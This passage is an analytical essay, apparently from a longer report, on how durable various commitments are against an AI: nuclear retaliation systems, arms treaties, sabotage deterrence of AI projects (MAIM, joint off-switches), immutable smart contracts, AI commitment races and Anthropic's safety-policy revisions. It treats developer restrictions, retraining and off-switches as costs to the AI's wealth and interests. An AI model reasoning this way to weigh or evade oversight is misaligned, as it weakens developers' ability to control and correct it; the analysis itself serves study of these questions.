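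### What could retaliation cost an AI?

These systems affect an AI indirectly, by restricting what a country can safely do. An AI loses something from those restrictions if it works for that country or owns property there. Suppose an AI plans military operations for a country, and the country avoids one of them for fear of nuclear retaliation. The operation would have earned the AI $1 billion, but the retaliation would have cost it $10 trillion.

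In the excess-loss formula, the demand is then one ten-thousandth of the harm. An FDT agent would refuse only if a reputation for refusing would have prevented more than 99.99% of such threats. Otherwise it would comply, as the repaired agent does, and the excess loss would be zero. Nuclear deterrence can therefore restrict an AI a great deal without exploiting any flaw in its reasoning.

An automated retaliation system could also mistakenly destroy what the AI values. If a false alarm triggers a launch, the AI has no chance to comply, and the damage is the same whether it is a causal reasoner or an FDT agent. The AI could protect itself by keeping copies and property in countries that are unlikely to be targets, but that wouldn't help if it values the people who live in the targeted countries.

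### Forty-two quiet years

A yearly average doesn't show what this second kind of loss is like. Suppose an AI owns $10 billion and faces a 0.1% chance each year of a war that would destroy all of it. Its expected loss in the first year is $10 million, the same as a fee of 0.1% of its wealth. Over 50 years, ignoring growth, the fee would leave it with about $9.5 billion, while the risk of war would give it a 95% chance of still having $10 billion and a 5% chance of having nothing. The AI could also see how much the fee was taking and adjust, whereas it might see no loss from the risk of war until it lost everything.

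The longer the system stays in place, the more likely it is to go off. With a trigger rate of 0.1% a year and a half-life of 2 years, it has a 0.3% chance of going off before someone dismantles it. With a half-life of 50 years, the chance is 6.7%. If nobody ever dismantles it, it will eventually go off.

We can't determine the true yearly risk of a retaliatory launch from the historical record. Perimeter has been in service for almost 42 years without launching a retaliatory strike, so averaging past losses would put the yearly loss at zero. But the chance of no launch in that time would have been 66% if the risk were 1% a year, and about 5% if it were 7% a year. The record is even weaker evidence if the system was off for most of those years, because we learn little from quiet years about how it would behave in a crisis.

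### Does a weapon aimed at states exploit an AI?

Soviet planners built Perimeter to deter the United States, and they would have built it whatever an AI might do decades later. Perimeter is therefore a blind commitment toward an AI, even if it was a predictive one toward the American government. The same is true of Britain's letters, as long as prime ministers write them with foreign governments in mind.

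That could change if governments start to rely on AI advisers. Suppose one country tests an old copy of a rival's adviser, finds that it recommends giving in to automated threats, and sets up such a threat for that reason. The threat would then be predictive, and a repaired agent would still recommend surrender if it believed the threat was based only on the old copy's behavior.

States may be more tempted to automate threats meant to coerce than threats meant to deter. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested automated threats on more than 100 sitting British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public, according to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*. In their scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that people would control the strike, and others that an automated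 system would react if it detected an intervention. The automated threat made the public over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons and the politicians about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defense, though most participants didn't change their position.

Coercion can also produce much more excess loss, because the demands are larger. Suppose giving in would cost the AI's side $1 trillion and the threatened strike would cost it $10 trillion. An FDT agent would refuse if refusing prevented more than 90% of such threats. If it prevented 95%, refusing would cost $500 billion on average. A repaired agent would give in and lose $1 trillion, so its excess loss would be $500 billion.

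Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that a country might pretend to have automated its weapons. A bluff costs much less than a real system, and the target can't easily check. With the figures above, even a causal reasoner should refuse if it thinks the strike is less than 10% likely to follow.

### How often do states keep military promises?

The best figures on whether states keep their wartime commitments come from alliances. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that allies kept their commitments about 75% of the time. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found a rate of 50%. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterward. A 2023 review by FFI, Norway's defense research establishment, also reports low rates in recent studies.

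The difference between 75% and 50% is enough to reverse an agent's choice. With the blackmail figures, if harm follows 75% of refusals, refusing costs $112.5 million on average. That is more than the $100 million demand, so a causal reasoner pays. At 50%, refusing costs $75 million on average, so it refuses. A causal reasoner would ignore the $1 billion restriction, which is backed by a threat of $10 trillion in harm, only if the chance of retaliation were below 0.01%.

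These rates come from promises that wars tested, which are probably weaker than most because an aggressor has more reason to attack a country whose allies it expects to stay out. Similarly, the political scientists Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies may look like reliable allies only because they tend to be in peaceful regions where nobody tests their commitments. A state is also probably more likely to retaliate for an attack on itself than to fight for an ally, and automation is meant to make retaliation even more likely.

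### Treaties that limit weapons, and weapons that remain

Arms agreements have a mixed record of survival:

| Arrangement | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | since 1970 | 56 |
| Perimeter | since 1985 | almost 42 |

The four treaties have been in force for a combined 132 years and three have ended, which gives a rate of about 2.3% a year and a half-life of about 30 years. Four famous treaties are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest much shorter lives than the rate at which single countries leave treaties in general would imply. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend New START largely to Russia's war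 in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear buildup.

Less ambitious arrangements can outlast the treaties around them. The United States and Russia still carry out a range of Cold War measures for reducing nuclear risk, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. One is an agreement to notify each other before certain missile launches, which makes either side less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

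An AI would benefit from treaties limiting weapons if they prevent accidental war. But when such a treaty expires, the weapons and the plans for using them remain. An AI that assumed these would lapse as quickly as the treaty would underestimate how long it stays exposed to retaliation.

### Promises to keep a person in charge

Governments have recently made several pledges that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of that decision. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), call this a valuable first step that leaves much to do. They also say that using AI in nuclear operations has become a lower priority at the Pentagon, which is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

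In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, no nuclear-armed state supported it, because they thought its vague wording could restrict military development. Some of those states still accept the principle. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India told a UN disarmament meeting on October 19, 2026, that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

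Before the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen that November, their negotiators discussed a joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear command. Moscow was wary of formal restrictions, according to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, which relayed the South China Morning Post's reporting. In the final text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three countries promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but don't mention AI.

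Even a firm pledge would leave open what counts as human control. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball sees a growing consensus on the principle but no agreed definitions or way to hold anyone accountable. He warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment. If an officer approves whatever the computer recommends, the response is automatic in practice. A repaired agent's present behavior can then influence the response only if the computer takes that behavior into account.

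### Sabotaging a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence aimed at AI projects, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if one state tried to gain dominance through a vastly more capable AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, whether they feared that the state would control the AI or that it would lose control.

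The proposed responses rise in severity. A rival first spies, then secretly degrades the AI's training. If that fails, it launches open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and after that it might bomb them. The most severe response is to attack or threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states already face this threat, because sabotage is easier than defense. They want governments to tell one another how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

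*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes how stable this would be, pointing out that threats of sabotage risk military escalation. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threatening missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives a partial answer. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone could harden a project enough to prevent sabotage. Building data centers deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They also propose that states agree not to build such fortifications, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. If projects remain vulnerable to sabotage, states are less likely to need an open attack, but a state could still misread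 an act of sabotage or answer it with force.

The Shenzhen declaration neither endorses MAIM nor rules it out. Covert sabotage would also leave little public evidence, so it is hard to check the claim that MAIM already describes how great powers behave.

MAIM differs from blackmail because a state that sabotages a dangerous project gets what it wants from the sabotage itself. A target known to refuse would have deterred the researcher with the virus, but an AI that refused to stay below some level of capability would give its rivals more reason to attack. An FDT agent would therefore gain nothing by refusing, so most of the AI's loss would not be excess loss.

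States following MAIM would keep spying on the AI and decide what to do as they went along, so most of the loss would also not come from a pre-existing commitment. A repaired agent could influence those states by accepting inspection or limiting what it does. An exception would be sabotage that someone prepared before the agent rewrote itself, such as hidden code that damages any training run above a certain size. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest joint off-switches, which would let several states disable a project together. The AI would keep some influence unless the switch tripped automatically at a fixed threshold instead of requiring a human decision.

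Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They expect states that want the benefits of more capable AI to accept verification, which would reduce the danger of sabotage. But even a temporary standoff could have a lasting effect on an AI's wealth. If it slowed the growth of that wealth from 10% a year to 5% for ten years, the AI would end the decade 37% poorer than it would otherwise have been, and it would stay 37% behind even if growth then returned to 10%.

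## Could code written by other AIs bind for ever?

Smart contracts depend much less than laws, treaties or even weapons on people who can later change their minds. A smart contract is a program that can hold money and pay it out under its own rules. It sits on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep in identical copies. On Ethereum, the main blockchain for such programs, the computers in the network each run the program and check that they agree on the result. Anyone can help confirm new entries by depositing 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and people who provably cheat lose some of their deposit. Nobody, including the publisher, can edit a contract's code once it is published.

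That is enough to make a threat binding. Suppose a company and an AI can earn $100 million from a joint project whose customers pay through Ethereum. Before the AI existed, the company deposited $90 million in a contract that will destroy the money if the company ever takes less than $90 million from a project of this kind. If the AI insists on an even split, the company would gain $50 million but lose its $90 million deposit, so it does better to walk away. The AI can read all this in the code. The company is now a rock, a party that can no longer negotiate, and it demands the same share as the earlier rock that demanded $90 out of $100.

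### Who can change a contract?

The threat fails if the company can still cancel it, because the company would rather cancel than lose the project. Even a repaired agent can then refuse, since its refusal causes the company to cancel the threat.

Authors can keep control by splitting a contract in two. Users deal with a proxy, which holds the money and runs the code in a second contract. Nobody can edit the code of either one, but the owner can publish a new contract and point the proxy to it instead.

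Few contracts can be changed if every contract counts equally. Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024), in *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design*, searched a collection of 44 million Ethereum contracts for seven published upgrade standards. About 3% were upgradeable, and owners had upgraded 0.34% of those, or roughly 4,500 contracts.

That search missed custom designs. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, looked instead at how contracts had behaved on Ethereum and a similar blockchain, BSC. They identified 830,387 upgradeable contracts and found that owners had changed about 10% of them. Only 30% of the changed contracts followed either of two main proxy standards. The 10% is probably too high for upgradeable contracts in general, because the study started from contracts that had already run code from more than one other contract.

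The figure is lower for proxies alone. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi et al., 2025) found that 14.2% of 50.8 million contracts were active proxies, but 99.56% of those had only ever used one set of instructions. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found that owners had upgraded 1.81% of 32,186 proxies. Even if those proxies had existed for only a year on average, owners upgraded them at a lower rate than countries replace their constitutions.

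Changeable contracts hold much more of the money than these counts suggest. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, checked the 500 Ethereum contracts with the largest ether balances for signs of an administrator's key, which can let its holder pause a contract, withdraw its funds or replace its code. At least 70 had one, and they held about 2.5 million ether. Such keys also control about $200 billion of digital dollars and other tokens backed by outside assets, up to a third of all the value on Ethereum. According to *SoK of RWA Tokenization* (2026), contracts tied to real-world assets have these keys because they must follow changes in the law, such as new names on a blacklist. A commitment backed by such assets may therefore last no longer than the laws that apply to them.

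Sometimes only a few people can change a contract. According to *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023), users of the finance project Convex vote on changes, but three of five keyholders must sign before a change takes effect. A company that wants to bind itself will write its contract without a key that allows changes, so contracts that carry threats are probably harder to change than contracts in general.

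### The DAO and Tornado Cash

In 2016 a hacker exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Nobody could edit the code, so the Ethereum community changed the blockchain's records to reverse the theft. People who opposed the change kept the old records on a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic, where the hacker's withdrawals still stand. Babbush and colleagues note that the community rejected a similar rescue in April 2018, and that its willingness to make such exceptions seems to have declined.

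The Tornado Cash case suggests the opposite. Tornado Cash mixes many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace who paid whom. The US Treasury sanctioned it for allegedly laundering money for criminals and North Korea, and six users sued. Tornado Cash had both changeable and unchangeable contracts, but Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) reports that the users based their suit on the unchangeable ones. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for the users. The sanctions law covers property, and the court held that these contracts aren't property because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) adds that even their creators can't.

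The two cases are compatible. No single person could have changed The DAO's code either, and it took a large part of the community to undo what the code had done. The court was interpreting one sanctions law and didn't decide whether a community could override a contract like Tornado Cash's.

An AI facing an ownerless contract has nobody to bargain with, but it could appeal to the blockchain's community. The appeal seems unlikely to succeed unless the contract also hurts many other users. The DAO's investors were part of the Ethereum community, whereas most users might see a threat against one AI as that AI's problem.

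### The advantage of moving first

Smart contracts favor whoever publishes first. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models publishing a contract as a player visibly removing some of its own future options. Schelling described this as a way to make a threat believable.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example with two players, here called Ann and Bob. Bob has a coin, which he can keep or give to Ann. Ann can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without contracts, Bob keeps the coin, because he knows Ann would never start the war. If Ann first publishes a contract that starts the war automatically unless she gets the coin, Bob hands it over.

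In general, the player who commits first can obtain any outcome the two could reach together, as long as the first player, acting alone, could bring about one that is worse for the other. Ann can therefore obtain any outcome except the war itself. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that going first is never a disadvantage in their model, since a player with nothing to gain can publish an empty contract.

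An earlier contract can also respond to a later one. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with Britain's letters of last resort. They imagine an enemy who will learn what the letters contain and has already told its submarines to attack if the letters order retaliation. A new prime minister must then either order retaliation and bring on the attack, or forbid it and leave Britain undefended.

Someone could use the same trick against self-modifying AIs by publishing a contract that imposes a loss on any AI that binds itself to refuse threats. Rewriting itself would then cause an AI to suffer that loss, so an AI that reasoned causally would stay as it was if the loss were larger than everything it expected the rewrite to save.

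All of this assumes that the player who moves second gives in whenever that is the better choice at that point, as a CDT agent does. But an FDT agent would give in too, unless almost none of these contracts were blind, because a war is so much worse than losing a coin.

Real smart contracts can usually destroy only the money they control, which makes refusing more attractive. In the joint project, as with the earlier rock, an FDT agent should refuse if more than a fifth of such commitments are predictive. If all of them are predictive, the AI's excess loss from giving in is the full $40 million difference between its share and an even split.

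Finding the best contract can also be very hard. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for two contracts when everyone can see every move, but they show that the general problem probably has no efficient algorithm. But a company can profit without finding the best contract.

Careful design offers better protection. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow systems, which hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. In one, a seller can publish a contract that forces the buyer to dispute delivery of an item that did arrive, and so lose a deposit. The other does the same job but is immune to such attacks.

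### Programs that read each other's code

AIs could also make commitments that depend on each other's code. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, describes IsMeBot, a simple program that the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004. IsMeBot reads its opponent's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, then cooperates if that code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

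Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, as in the copying example earlier. If one player has chosen IsMeBot, the other gets 2 by choosing it too and at most 1 by choosing anything else. Two purely selfish players can therefore cooperate in a single game, without a shared history or a court. But the programs must match exactly, so if one player adds even a harmless comment to the code, both programs defect.

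Critch studies a sturdier program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. They might seem bound to wait for each other until they give up and defect, and Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got this wrong at first. The two cooperate because of a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a mathematical system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. Their code guarantees that a proof of it would make it true, so a proof exists and they find it.

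These programs do little harm to a repaired agent if they read its current code. The agent has a causal reason to become something that FairBot will cooperate with, and it could send a copy of IsMeBot to deal with IsMeBot. If the rules didn't allow the copy, IsMeBot would defect against an FDT agent too, so the repaired agent would have no excess loss. The repaired agent does worse than an FDT agent only against a program that relies on code from before the cutoff.

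### Why AIs might commit too early

In a commitment race, each agent tries to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. Kokotajlo's account of these races rests partly on the view that AIs can bind themselves more firmly than people can. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, people rarely manage a lifelong commitment just by deciding on one, but an AI could do so by altering its code. Others may also find an AI's commitment easier to believe, especially if they can predict its reasoning. Some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may also restrain AIs less, since an AI that doesn't expect to meet many powerful agents has less reason to fear looking weak. Kokotajlo adds that people do carry out brutal threats, particularly where no authority can stop them, and says he holds his claims weakly.

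An AI that can write a commitment into its own code can usually delete it later, unless the new code also removes any wish to do so. Developers can also remove the commitment by retraining the AI. Other parties can't check a language model's promise by reading its weights, so an AI that wants others to believe a commitment would do better to put it outside itself, such as in a smart contract or a simple program that others can inspect.

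All the AIs in such a race would benefit from learning more before committing, but each gains by committing before the others. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't make herself go through with it, but a newly built AI might be able to. One objection is that an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for many other bad arguments and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but wouldn't count on it.

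In such a race, "first" refers to what each agent knew when it committed, not when it did so. Even so, a causal reasoner can't escape old threats by binding itself before it reads about them, because its exception for old threats also covers those it hasn't discovered yet.

### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda gives an example of how a race to make commitments could go wrong. Two AIs contest a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Neither can immediately check what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand and find out too late that their demands add up to 120%.

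The table shows what one AI receives if we also assume that a clash destroys the whole resource and that two uncommitted AIs would split it evenly.

| | Other AI stays uncommitted | Other AI locks in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Stay uncommitted | 50% | 40% |
| Lock in 60% | 60% | nothing |

Locking in is better on average if the chance that the other AI has also locked in is below 20%. If a clash still left each AI with 30%, that threshold would rise to 50%, so less damaging conflict can encourage tougher demands.

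The Center doubts that it would be enough for each AI to drop its demand on finding that the other's is incompatible. If one AI can see that the other will back down, it has a reason to demand more, so each may decide to stick with an unconditional demand.

### What a later AI would inherit

Suppose one of these successors is still running ten years later, when it meets a new AI and again demands 60%. Compared with an even split, the new AI loses 10% of the resource by giving in and 50% by refusing.

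The commitment is blind toward the new AI if the successor's maker was thinking only of its old rival and would have locked in the same demand whatever later AIs were like. Any agent that recognized this would take the 40%. The commitment is predictive if the maker also expected later AIs to give in and would otherwise have demanded less. An AI that can't tell the two apart should refuse only if more than 80% of such commitments are predictive. If 90% are, an FDT agent refuses and loses 5% of the resource on average, while a repaired agent gives in and loses 10%, so the excess loss is 5% of the resource.

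Most existing smart contracts are blind, like most laws. A lending contract sells any borrower's collateral when its price falls, and its author would have written the same code even if one borrower had objected. Threats from other AIs are more likely to be predictive, because the agents in Kokotajlo's races threaten only those who might give in. An AI could test a threat on copies of an existing target, but if nobody had built the target yet, the AI would have to guess how AIs generally respond. FDT doesn't settle whether a threat based on such a guess is predictive.

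Old commitments could also harm an AI that nobody had in mind when making them. If two older AIs punish bullies but define a fair bargain differently, as in Kokotajlo's example, both could treat a new AI that uses a third definition as a bully. And a new AI may have its own commitments. If its maker locked it into demanding 60%, it will lose whenever another party is just as firmly committed to an incompatible demand, even if it would rather compromise.

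### How binding code ends

A contract can respond only to what it can detect. In the joint project, the company's contract detects payments on Ethereum. If the customers paid through a bank instead, the company could accept an even split and keep its deposit, which both it and the AI would prefer to losing the project. To prevent this, the contract would need an oracle, an account that reports outside facts to the blockchain. Whoever runs the oracle could make a mistake, stop reporting or change sides. The contract also has to identify its target by something like an account, and an AI willing to abandon its account can open a new one.

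A contract does nothing until someone sends it an instruction and pays the fee for running it. An author who wanted a threat to outlast everyone involved would have to make sure somebody always had a reason to trigger it.

If nobody can change a contract's code, nobody can repair it. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a future quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break the signatures that protect Ethereum accounts within minutes. Ethereum can adopt new cryptography, but this wouldn't fix the old cryptography inside contracts already published. An attacker with such a computer might be able to empty one of these contracts and end the commitment it enforced. An owner who can change a contract could move it to safer code in time, so changeable contracts may outlast unchangeable ones, much as flexible constitutions tend to outlast rigid ones.

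The blockchain itself could fail. Contracts can survive major changes to it, as they did in 2022 when Ethereum replaced its method of agreeing on new entries. But if attackers gained control of more than two thirds of the deposits that secure the network, its rules would provide no way to recover. According to Babbush and colleagues, users would have to agree on the last valid record and move to a new version. They could drop an old contract in the process, but restoring the record would normally restore the contract too.

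Ethereum has run for a little over eleven years. Even with a 6% chance of failing each year, it would have had about an even chance of lasting this long, so we can't infer from its record whether it will survive for decades or centuries. Suppose an ownerless contract costs an AI $1 million a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that the network fails and a 0.2% chance that the community overrides the contract. The expected cost is about $83 million without discounting, or $16 million at a 5% discount rate. If the network never failed, those figures would rise to $500 million and about $19 million. To eliminate the remaining 0.2% chance, users would have to refuse every future request for an exception like the one they made for The DAO.

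## How firm are the policies that AI developers have announced?

An AI's developer is better placed to make a predictive commitment than any other party the AI will deal with, because the developer can test a threat on its own model far more easily than an outsider can. It holds the original weights, runs trials before each release, and can base its policy on the behavior it expects.

Suppose that in trials a model takes on extra work when its developer threatens to cut off computing power the model values. The developer would also lose customers if it carried out the threat, so it would never have made the threat if the model had ignored it in the trials. Say the extra work costs the model the equivalent of $1 million a year, and losing the computing power would cost it $3 million. By the excess-loss formula, an FDT agent refuses if more than two thirds of such threats are predictive. If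 all of them are, the FDT agent loses nothing, while an agent that repaired itself after the threat was in place loses $1 million a year for as long as the policy lasts.

The safety policies that developers publish work differently. They set out when a company will pause, restrict or retrain a model because it has become dangerous. Restricting a dangerous model is useful in itself, and a company whose model was unwilling to accept limits would have more reason to impose them. The AI therefore can't deter the company by refusing, as with sabotage under MAIM, and its excess loss is close to zero. Its total loss may still be large, depending on how long the company keeps the policy.

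### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The dates below come from Anthropic's list of versions, and most of the descriptions come from the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In effect from | Days since the last version | Main change |
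|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; full testing every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | Splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | Stops requiring security against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite, without the unconditional pause pledge |
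| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | Rewords the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | Gives Anthropic's oversight trust more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | Rewords the AI research threshold again |

The average interval is 128 days, but half of the intervals are under 44 days. Version 3.4 was still current in mid-November 2026.

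OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their safety frameworks too. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and first replaced it 16 months later, in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, revised it about nine months later, in February 2025, and revised it again about seven and a half months after that, in September 2025.

Counting versions overstates how fast commitments lapse, because most revisions leave most of the text alone. Following particular promises is more informative. Anthropic's original schedule of testing every three months lasted 13 months. In its first-year review, the company found it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it also narrowed the security they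 had to provide, saying the dangers in question didn't call for protection against insiders. A later rule that all staff with regular clearance should see unredacted risk reports lasted at most 134 days before the company replaced it with a requirement that at least 200 employees see them.

Anthropic has done better with goals it chose because they were achievable. Version 3.0 introduced a public list of these goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. By April 2026 the company had launched the ambitious security research projects it had promised there. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also built an internal system for finding ways past its safeguards on biological weapons, and finished 87 days before the deadline. These goals served the company's interests, so meeting them is weak evidence of how it would treat a promise that had come to conflict with those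 interests.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. The policy's most demanding promise, which was there from the start, was that the company would stop if a model reached a certain level of capability and the matching safeguards were not in place. Anthropic specified the safeguards for the lower levels in detail but left those for the fourth level and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

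When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said that parts of this plan had worked. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters for dangerous content, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. But the company had expected a crossed threshold to give a clear signal that would persuade governments and rivals to act, and the signals were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in.

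Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the safeguards for the higher levels looked very hard for one company to achieve. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, the strictest security standard for protecting model weights is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the blank levels in a way that made them easy to comply with, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

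Anthropic divided the policy into what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It describes the goals in its Roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared."

Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has a very capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither covers the case where a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly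 consider pausing in other cases too, and version 3.1 made explicit that it may, but it has not committed to doing so.

OpenAI's commitments have also depended on rivals. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its 2018 charter, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with compatible values if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and the details of any assistance would be negotiated case by case. Anthropic's first delay condition applies when Anthropic is ahead, while OpenAI's clause applies when OpenAI is behind, but each company judges for itself whether its condition has been met.

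Opinions differ on whether dropping the pledge made things worse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That conclusion assumes that Anthropic would have broken the pledge when it came due, in which case the pledge was never a commitment in the strict sense.

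The pledge lasted 889 days, or about 2.4 years. If that is the average for such pledges, they expire at a rate of 41% a year, and a demand of $1 million a year under such a policy would have an expected cost of $2.4 million. The same demand in a typical national constitution would cost about $26 million. But one pledge is very little evidence, since its lifetime is consistent with an average anywhere from eight months to 96 years. It is also an obvious example because Anthropic dropped it, so it may not be typical.

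Anthropic made the pledge and removed it in reaction to rivals, governments and the limits of testing. None of the reasons it gave concerned how Claude would respond.

### What happened when a threshold arrived

In version 3.4, Anthropic says its AI research threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Twice the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

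In the latest rewording, Anthropic settled a hard case by deciding that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much, leaving overall progress constant. It decided this because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* after examining confidential company data. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 9, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that the model probably didn't meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging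 Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the statement to investors on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall rate of progress.

Under version 3.4, outsiders must now review any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold, and the two conditions for delay become relevant, but meeting the threshold doesn't in itself require a pause. Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. An AI that planned around that policy in 2025 would have expected much stricter rules than those in force when the threshold was met.

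### Fourteen days

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days and says that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company says that the training delay freed staff to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

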